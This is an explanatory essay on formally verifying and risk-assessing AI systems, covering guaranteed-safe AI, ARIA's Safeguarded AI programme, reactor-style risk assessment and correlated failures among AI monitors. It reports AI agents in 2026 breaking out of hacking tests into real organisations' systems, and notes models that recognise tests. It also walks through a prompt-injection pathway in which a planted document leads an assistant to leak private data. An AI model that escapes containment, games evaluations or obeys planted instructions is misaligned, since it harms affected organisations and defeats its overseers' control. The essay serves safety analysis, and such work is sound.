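Dolcetti and colleagues note that language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. That is more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the 2026 competition, and the results for vision transformers suggest that a language model would be hard to verify even at a fraction of that size. Any proof would also apply only to one exact set of parameters, so a developer who retrained the model would have to repeat the verification.

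The competition comes closest to language with its sentence classifiers. One detects when a user asks whether the chatbot is a robot, and the other deals with requests for medical advice. For each of many sentences, the designers generated variants with the same meaning and used an existing language model, Sentence-BERT, to convert each variant into a list of numbers, which gives the coordinates of a point. They then drew the smallest box around those points and asked whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

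The classifier has only 128 hidden units, and the proof covers only what happens after Sentence-BERT has converted the text into an embedding. A rewording that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box. Many points inside the box may also not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless.

Researchers have also tried to prove properties of part of a language model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works at the scale of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It replaces one mechanism in the model, a "quote circuit" with three connections, with a short symbolic program and verifies the result on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. Running the model on those prompts would be enough to check its answers, but the proof also shows that each of the three connections is necessary and that the decision stays the same under small changes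 to the model's internal values. The paper states that this does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

The other obstacle is deciding what to prove, and more computing power would not remove it. Seshia and colleagues thought it might be impossible to write a formal specification for a task that resembles a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A general-purpose chatbot performs such a task. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer that covers every subject a user might raise.

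It is more realistic to verify a small component with a narrow job. The paper on sentence classifiers suggests using verified networks as filters that screen what reaches a larger model. Such a filter would resemble the simple backup at Sizewell B, except that it would have to recognise dangerous requests however they are worded, rather than detect a measurable condition.

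## Can an AI system be proved safe in the world it acts on?

A proof about a neural network can show that its outputs stay within certain limits, but whether an output does harm depends on how the world responds to it. A steering command that is safe on an empty road can be deadly on a crowded one. Proving that an AI system causes no harm therefore also requires a mathematical model of how the world responds to the system.

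### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a family of methods for doing this. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
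- a verifier, which shows that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

The specification should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the model can't be exact, it should allow for more outcomes than can really happen.

The cooling system from the earlier sections can show how the parts fit together. Suppose an AI system designs a new controller for it. Let x be the machine's temperature above its target, in degrees. According to the world model, the controller removes a tenth of the excess each minute, and the machine adds w, which is at most 1 degree:

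next x = 0.9x + w, with w between 0 and 1

The specification is that x never exceeds 10. If x is at most 10 now, it is at most 9 + 1 = 10 a minute later, so a machine that starts at its target temperature stays within the limit forever. The verifier only has to check this arithmetic, regardless of how the AI arrived at the controller. But if the machine adds 2 degrees a minute instead of 1 on a hot day, its temperature passes the limit after seven minutes, even though the theorem is still true.

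A guarantee can also limit the probability of failure without ruling it out. Suppose the probability that w exceeds 1 is at most one in a million each minute. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the probability of w exceeding 1 at some point in a day is at most about 0.0014. Over a year, that upper limit rises to about 0.53, which guarantees very little. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and shutting it down safely if nobody can verify it again at the end.

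Their definition even allows an estimate that approaches the right answer with more computing time. For a strong guarantee, however, they want to know how large the error could still be when the computation stops.

### Why tests are not enough for them

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone with access to a model could also plant a hidden trigger that is practically impossible for testers to find. Even accurate test results may stop applying, for example if people get used to driverless cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

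One of their examples overstates what tests can show. They suggest that if a car drives a million miles without needing help, it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles would have a 37 percent chance of passing the same test.

They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4 percent per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but it gives only weak support for proofs, because bridge engineers rely on measured material strengths and inspections as well as calculations. A stronger reason for proofs is that an attacker, or an AI system that recognises tests, can behave well on every test that people try. Even then, a proof helps only if the world model includes whatever the attacker or the system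 does next.

Dalrymple and colleagues still want developers to use tests, and say their approach may not be the only route to a quantitative guarantee. Two of them, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, had made a stronger claim in the subtitle of a 2023 paper, where they called provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking).

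Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs to cover the hardware too, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips they run on. Engineers would first prove that simple sensors, memory devices and processors each meet their specifications, then combine them into larger systems and prove those as well. Ordinary verified software would replace neural networks where possible. Their examples include AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time.

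These are useful things to prove, but they don't rule out other paths. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention one alternative, extracting a readable set of rules from a trained network and proving that the rules are safe.

### Two promises about a DNA synthesizer

DNA synthesizers make DNA to order, and a few of the sequences a customer might request belong to dangerous viruses. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a narrow claim and a broad claim that a synthesizer's maker might want to prove.

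The narrow promise is that the machine cannot make certain known pathogens. If L is a list of forbidden sequences, the specification could be

for every order s, if the machine makes s, then s contains no sequence in L

The engineers have to prove that every order goes through the check, that the check compares sequences correctly, and that nothing else can send instructions to the part that makes the DNA. This proof requires no biology and would be similar to those for operating systems and compilers.

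The broad promise is that the machine rejects any sequence that people could use to make pathogens, poisons or other harmful substances, while accepting sequences that benefit health. For this promise, the world model has to describe how molecular structure relates to disease. An AI "bioengineering agent" would show, for each order, whether the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious bound.

| | Narrow promise | Broad promise |
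|---|---|---|
| Specification | Never make a sequence on the list | Never make a sequence that people could use to cause harm, but do make beneficial ones |
| World model | The machine and its software | The machine, the biology of everything the DNA could affect, and what customers might do with it |
| What the verifier must show | Every order passes a correct comparison with the list | The risk from each order is below the bound |
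| What can still go wrong | A dangerous sequence is missing from the list | The biological model is wrong |

Under the narrow promise, safety depends on how complete the list is. A new or unrecognised pathogen passes the check because nobody has listed it. The maker can also reject sequences that resemble listed ones, but then has to decide how much resemblance is too much, which is again a biological question. Even if similarity is a good guide for ordinary orders, it may not be for a sequence designed to pass.

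A broad promise to avoid harm doesn't require a list of specific harms, but it moves nearly all the difficulty into the world model. The specification's two requirements, avoiding harm and carrying out orders, also conflict, since a machine that refuses every order meets the first perfectly but is useless.

### Can anyone build the world model?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticised Tegmark and Omohundro for proposing that DNA synthesizers verify that what they make is safe for humans. He compared this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", partly because biologists still don't know what all human DNA does. Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs against properties they should always satisfy, and he likes formal verification as one method among several.

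The objection about biology applies to the proposal's broad promise but not to the narrower, list-based one. Defenders sometimes reply that critics attack a broader promise than the one proposed. They are only partly right, because Dalrymple and colleagues attribute the narrow promise to Tegmark and Omohundro but include the broad one among their own examples.

Proving the broad promise would require a full simulation, which is far beyond what biologists can model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of an infection can last for years.

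However, a proof does not need a full simulation. The cooling proof uses only a limit on how much heat the machine adds per minute, not a model of its atoms. A crude, cautious model is enough whenever keeping some simple quantity within a limit prevents harm. Nobody has found such a quantity that separates harmful from harmless DNA and still lets biologists do their work.

Measurement is a separate obstacle, because even with perfect laws of physics, a prediction has to start from the current state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that cannot be derived from physics alone. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain in the same detail would need about a million times as much. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to infer the missing facts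 from data and allow for the uncertainty, which would give a probability bound rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

The most general objection applies to every formal proof: theorems are about symbols, while harm happens to people.

Defenders answer that engineers can design a system, and sometimes its surroundings, to make a proof possible. An owner who can't predict the weather can put the cooled machine in an air-conditioned room, where a limit of 1 degree a minute is easier to justify. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the system to check its world model as it runs and hand over to a trustworthy backup if the model looks wrong. Both measures suit a machine whose temperature rises over several minutes while a sensor measures it, but they suit a synthesizer much less well, because its products leave the building and a mistake may go unnoticed until a patient gets sick.

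To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. One is that the guarantee can include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is safe according to the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

As in the cooling example, even a tiny ε adds up over a year. Someone also has to estimate ε, and a biologist who cannot predict what a new sequence does will struggle to say how often such predictions are wrong.

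Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. But this doesn't show that the kind of model a safety proof needs is possible. An attacker only has to predict the result of one plan that works, while a proof has to cover every plan. The attacker's model may also be a network that no person can read. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that, for human behaviour, there may be a trade-off between how well people can understand a model and how well it predicts.

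Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them as regulators do with a risk assessment. Hatfield-Dodds thinks "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

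Moving the problem can still be progress if the new problem is smaller. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. Anyone can check the rules, and a verifier can use them to check the moves of a program that nobody understands. The rules for checking DNA against a list are similarly simple. But a world model covering the biology of every possible sequence would probably be harder to get right than the screening system it was supposed to check.

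An untrusted AI could do much of the proving, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. They propose AI systems that only prove theorems and add them to a library, so that they never learn to influence people. This is a good answer to worries about the labour of proof or an AI that submits a false proof. It doesn't help with measurement or biology, because no small program can check whether a world model is true. If an AI writes the world model and leaves out a dangerous use of a sequence, the checker will accept a valid proof that doesn't account for that use.

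### What the Safeguarded AI programme has built

Dalrymple then set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to test the idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to use advanced AI in safety-critical businesses under mathematical guarantees. This was supposed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which checks that the AI's actions meet a specification.

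*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine British teams had funding by April 2025 to develop methods for such guarantees. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes one group's work on the supply of medicines. The group interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and looked for promising uses. It is now building and testing products with companies. This is useful groundwork, but it is still some way from a guaranteed system in regular service.

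Late in 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It said that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In the revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

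The programme still funds work on world models, but mostly on the languages and tools for writing them. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which together are supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. People and AI systems would use these languages to describe systems that combine software, physical processes and chance.

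Other researchers are trying to automate the search for certificates, which are mathematical objects whose existence shows that a property holds. The limit x ≤ 10 was a simple certificate in the cooling example. Finding a certificate by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid may be hopeless. Ammann wants AI to search for certificates and a small trusted program to check them. This could allow proofs for much more complicated controllers, though each proof would still depend on the model of the grid.

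The programme now concentrates its applications on cybersecurity. ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of the threat, but the new focus also avoids much of the difficulty of building world models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, limits the work to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending bits to a machine. The world model then has to cover software, hardware and the messages that can reach them, but can leave out human bodies and the weather.

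### Proofs about the software that an AI uses

AI agents act through ordinary software, such as operating systems, web browsers and databases. Engineers can prove properties of that software without proving anything about the AI. Suppose an agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, and the specification is that nothing in the sandbox can connect to a server outside an approved list. The proof can allow for any behaviour by the agent, just as the seL4 proofs do for programs that run on the kernel. It then covers a deceptive agent as well as an honest one, and nobody has to analyse the agent's billions of parameters.

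An agent can still do harm through an approved connection. It might send a valid-looking request that triggers an unknown flaw in the server at the other end, or persuade a person to do something dangerous. Proving that the sandbox holds doesn't rule out these harms, because that proof models only the sandbox. Ruling them out would require a model of everything the agent can reach.

Some practical evidence supports using verified software to protect systems. ARIA cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Those tests are evidence that the software resists hacking, but they do not show that the helicopter is safe to fly.

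Language models can already write some verified software. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 ready-made specifications. Existing models produced verified programs for 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean.

By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals divides the work into eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, independent attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the team then reviews the results and chooses its next target. The call scheduled the first cycle for 1 September to late October 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

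ARIA includes the attackers because the proofs may miss real attacks. The programme is also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases in specifications.

A buyer also needs to know that a proof describes the system they are using, which Ammann lists among the programme's open challenges. The owner of a DNA synthesizer can inspect the machine for altered parts, though a thorough inspection may mean taking it apart. Someone who uses an AI model over the internet sees only its replies and cannot tell from them whether the company is running the version the proof covers.

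Even a perfect proof about software would not cover some attacks. ARIA's definition of "pure cyber" leaves out tricking people, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as information that leaks through a chip's power use. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so these proofs would not cover the attacks behind the other 60 to 70 percent.

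## Can the risk of a general-purpose AI system be modelled as a reactor's is?

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose AI system is safe in the real world, but developers still have to decide whether to train and release one. Reactor engineers make similar decisions without a proof by using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), but PRA depends on several things that reactors have and AI systems mostly lack.

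### What the method needs

| What an analyst needs | Reactor | General-purpose AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Separable components | Pumps, valves and breakers that engineers can diagram and test one at a time | A network that nobody knows how to divide into parts with separate failure rates |
| Failure data | Decades of records of similar parts | Few records, mostly about older models |
| Fixed behaviour | A valve that obeys the same physics every day | Behaviour that changes with new versions, tools and users |
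| A bounded set of end states | A short list, such as core damage with or without a large release | Any harm that the system, or someone using it, could cause |

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that ordinary event trees are not enough because an AI system can find routes to failure that nobody included in the tree. Unlike a pump, which cannot search for a way around a closed valve, an agent working on a task may try several ways around a blocked connection.

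For most current general-purpose AI systems, it is an exaggeration to compare modelling their risk to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs, since a released model's parameters normally stay the same until the developer updates it. But developers connect the model to new tools, users find new things to do with it, and a new version may replace it within months, so failure data from last year may describe a different system.

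The safeguards around the model are more like a reactor. Sandboxes, network filters, alarms and the people who answer them all have failure modes, and the operator can test them and count the failures, so an analyst can build a reasonable fault tree. It is much harder to estimate how often the model will do something that requires these safeguards, and how much harm will follow if they fail.

### From a property of the system to a harm

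Wisakanto and colleagues keep the structure of a PRA but accept much rougher inputs. Their assessor works through these steps:

1. Describe the system, its safeguards and its intended use, and choose how detailed the assessment will be.
2. Go through a list of the system's "aspects": its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and surroundings that let it act, and the parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be and the others stayed the same. Include harm from doing a dangerous task well as well as harm from mistakes.
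3. Turn each serious hazard into a pathway from the system to the harm. The assessor can work forward, as in an event tree, or backward, as in a fault tree, and should consider how the harm could spread. If many hospitals use similar models, for example, they may all misdiagnose the same group of patients.
4. Place the harm in one of six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic.
5. Estimate the likelihood of each step, then place the whole pathway in one of nine likelihood bands. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything beyond one in a trillion.
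6. Record the evidence, the assumptions and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong.

A spreadsheet then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

One of their example pathways concerns an assistant that answers questions using a store of documents. An outsider plants a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant adds it to the store, retrieves it during a routine query, follows the instructions and sends private data to the outsider. The pathway runs from an aspect of the assistant, its ability to take in outside documents, to a harm, the loss of privacy.

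Suppose an assessor wants to estimate the probability that this happens at one company within a year. The probability ranges below are invented, and each applies only if the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Evidence for the estimate | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plants a malicious document | Attacks on similar companies | 0.1 to 1 |
| The assistant adds it to the store | Tests of the filter on incoming documents | 0.1 to 1 |
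| The assistant follows the hidden instructions | Attempts by red teamers, testers who play the attacker | 0.1 to 1 |
| The data leaves the company | Tests of the filter on outgoing messages | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The assessor could choose a severity band based on the number of people whose data is in the store and the cost of earlier breaches.

Wisakanto and colleagues imagine a red-team test in which attackers bypass a safety filter 30 percent of the time. They would treat this result as only partial evidence, because real conditions may differ from the test. The risk also depends on how many attempts an attacker makes. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes ten has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

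Multiplying the lower ends of the four bands gives 0.00001, and multiplying the upper ends gives 0.1. The result spans a factor of 10,000, although the assessor knew each input to within a factor of ten. The errors will usually partly cancel. If they are independent, and every value in a band is equally plausible on a logarithmic scale, 95 percent of the results fall within a range that spans a factor of about 170. That range is still too wide to fit in one band, which spans a factor of ten, so the assessor has to choose a band by judgement.

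When team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the framework uses the highest estimate. It also reports only the highest risk level for each group of aspects, whereas a reactor assessment adds up the frequencies of all sequences with the same outcome. If 100 separate pathways each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing the same disaster, the total chance would be about one in 100, but the highest single estimate would still be one in 10,000. A separate table counts the scenarios in each pair of bands, so a careful reader could notice that the highest estimate understates the total risk.

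Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may be unable to reproduce each other's results, and that rare events leave little data for checking those results. Their spreadsheet was an early test version. Several teams could assess one AI system separately, as researchers had teams do with the ammonia plant, to show whether the bands produce more agreement than point estimates.

### Estimating what AI adds to an existing danger

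Analysts can narrow the problem by estimating how much AI increases a harm that already happens without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with a baseline for attacks made without AI, divided into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It then uses AI systems' scores on hacking tests to estimate how much they would change each risk factor. A Bayesian network combines the estimates, and repeated sampling shows how uncertain the total is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the general method.

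Cyberattacks are common enough to provide data for the baseline, which is an advantage. Estimating how actual attacks would change based on a test score is the weak point. Some of these estimates come from people and some from language models, and there are few outcomes to check either against.

A model of biological misuse would need a similar estimate of how much AI helps a novice in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues measured this in a randomised trial, published in February 2026, with AI models from mid-2025. Among participants with access to AI, 5.2 percent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered novices' chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

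The uncertainty grows when a pathway needs several tasks in a row. If five tasks all had the same multiplier, the chance of completing them would change by a factor of

0.74⁵ ≈ 0.2 at the lower end, 1.4⁵ ≈ 5 at the central estimate and 2.62⁵ ≈ 120 at the upper end

This calculation exaggerates the upper end, since a multiplier of 2.62 is impossible for any task that novices already complete more than 38 percent of the time. Even so, a risk estimate based on this trial could show that AI reduces the danger or greatly increases it. The trial also cannot show how much newer models help. Most other inputs to misuse models are not based on any randomised trial.

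STPA, which looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback, avoids these estimates because it does not calculate a probability. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a published safety argument for an AI system and found that it can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. This is a modest result, since almost any systematic method should do the same. Mylius recommends using STPA to check existing methods, such as capability tests and emergency procedures, rather than replace them. This is sensible, particularly when the probabilities are so uncertain.

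### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers examine a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If a safety claim multiplies the failure probabilities of several such safeguards, its accuracy depends on whether they fail on the same cases.

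Experiments with multiple-choice questions suggest that different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models substantially agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In the most surprising case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer who chose these two models for diversity would have gained almost none. Neither company had publicly described a direct connection between the models.

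In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

A safeguard doesn't have to use a majority vote, however, because a developer can stop an action if any one monitor objects. The more relevant figure is then the 1.6 percent of questions that all 15 models got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the models would all have failed on only about one question in 33,000, even if each had been wrong half the time. The best single model failed about six times as often as the whole group. This probably overstates the group's advantage, because with 15 models some will pick the right option by luck. An alarm that any monitor can trigger will also produce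 more false alarms.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives weaker evidence of the same kind. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four models got the same six wrong. Most of these shared mistakes were confident. But the sample was small, at least one comparison was not statistically significant, and some questions may have been faulty.

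Agreement between models that are both wrong is also not quite what a safety analyst needs. A monitor that can answer only "harmful" or "harmless" has just one way to be wrong, so two monitors that miss the same harmful action always agree. The analyst needs to know how often both miss it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a more useful measure:

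shared error = cases where both models give the same wrong answer / cases where at least one is wrong

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If their mistakes were independent, 1 percent of harmful actions would get past both, which is about 5 percent of the actions that at least one monitor misses (0.01 / 0.19). If that overlap were 50 percent instead, 6.7 percent of harmful actions would get past both. The second monitor would then catch only a third of the actions the first missed, and a safety case that multiplied the two miss rates would understate the share that gets past both almost sevenfold.

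No experiment described here measured this for monitors watching a real agent, so the true figure could be better or worse. Until someone measures it, an assessor should not multiply the failure probabilities of two AI monitors, even if they come from different companies. A safeguard that works differently is more likely to help. For example, cutting a computer off from the internet does not depend on an AI model detecting a harmful action, though it can still fail through a gap in the network, as OpenAI found in 2026.

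### When the test is the hazard

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models that Anthropic was evaluating also reached real organisations' systems that year, because the tests were misconfigured. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports another incident at OpenAI, in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task.

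A test of hacking ability has to let a model try to hack something. If the barrier around the test has a gap, the test itself can become the initiating event of an accident. A similar thing happened at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, where a fire started when workers used a candle to check for air leaks.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes its risk assessments, on 28 May, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It treats evaluations as a source of evidence and does not list them as a possible source of harm. Its definition of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls, but it does not list an evaluation as a way this could happen. The framework is a public summary, and OpenAI's staff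 may have considered the possibility elsewhere.

Wisakanto and colleagues' method could have included it. They list unrestricted internet access as a possible start to a pathway, and an assessor could have asked what a model might do with that access during an evaluation. But they mainly warn that safeguards that work in tests may fail in deployment, whereas in these incidents the safeguards failed during the tests.

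OpenAI changed how it contains models after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the attack showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most capable models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to escape from the system that contains them. This test is demanding, but it may miss a gap that a later model finds.

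### What developers and regulators ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Wisakanto and colleagues, the third draft asked companies to analyse "systemic" risks (roughly, risks of severe, large-scale harm), decide whether they were acceptable, and report on the safety and security of each model.

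OpenAI uses its framework as its public summary under the code and as the document that California's law on advanced AI requires. OpenAI says it models systemic risks before deployment and estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of its four risk categories. It is still developing a method for the fourth, harmful manipulation.

The framework defines severity numerically: it covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But its section on accepting risk gives no maximum probability for such an incident, whereas the FAA publishes one for each class of aircraft failure. OpenAI instead defines tiers by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. It treats the result of a single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and it has assumed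 that a model crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that it had. These precautions are sensible, but an outsider cannot use them to calculate how much risk the company accepts.

OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which one of the most capable models learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

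*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or public use of the finished model. They recommend secure records of what agents do, so that investigators can trust them, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any of them should be able to veto the run. This makes it harder for one enthusiastic manager to push a run through. But all these reviewers work for the company, and a safety case can miss real dangers when everyone involved already assumes that the system is safe, as the Nimrod's did.

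By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. In December, according to InfoCom, it proposed that all companies be required to show adequate safeguards before a model passed an agreed capability limit. It wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures. Perplexity measures ability, so even a perfect version would not show how likely a model is to cause harm. The proposal left open who would enforce the limits.

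There is no settled standard for what an AI safety case must contain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about these cases as "nascent".

### Should regulators demand numbers?

The best argument for estimating the risk numerically is the one Apostolakis made for reactors, that the uncertainties exist whether or not anyone does an assessment. A developer who calls a disaster "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a million, and nobody can challenge the estimate until it is more specific. Breaking the estimate into steps also shows which evidence is missing. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a very rough estimate can be enough when the possible harm is enormous. If an accident could kill a million people, and its probability is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the expected number of deaths is between 100 and 10,000. A cheap safeguard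 that removed most of this risk would be worth having at either end of the range.

Opponents can point out that nobody has the data to support such a range. A regulator who required a probability below one in a million would probably get such an estimate, because the developer chooses the pathways, estimates the steps and benefits from a low answer. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves warn that bad incentives could seriously degrade an assessment. The estimate would also leave out hazards that nobody had listed. Tests of hacking ability may have been one such hazard before July 2026. Even for reactors, which have far better data, the NRC did not make its core damage benchmark a licensing requirement.

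The opponents are right about a single pass mark for the whole system, but their objection is much weaker for parts whose failures developers can count. Regulators could ask how often red teams escape from a sandbox, how many planted harmful actions a monitor misses, and how many of those a second monitor also misses. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An outside inspector could plant test cases to check whether this happens.

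Where nobody can count how often a step happens, a regulator could still ask for an estimated range, the reasons behind it and the evidence that would change it. As with reactors, a rough estimate is a better reason to add a safeguard than to remove one.
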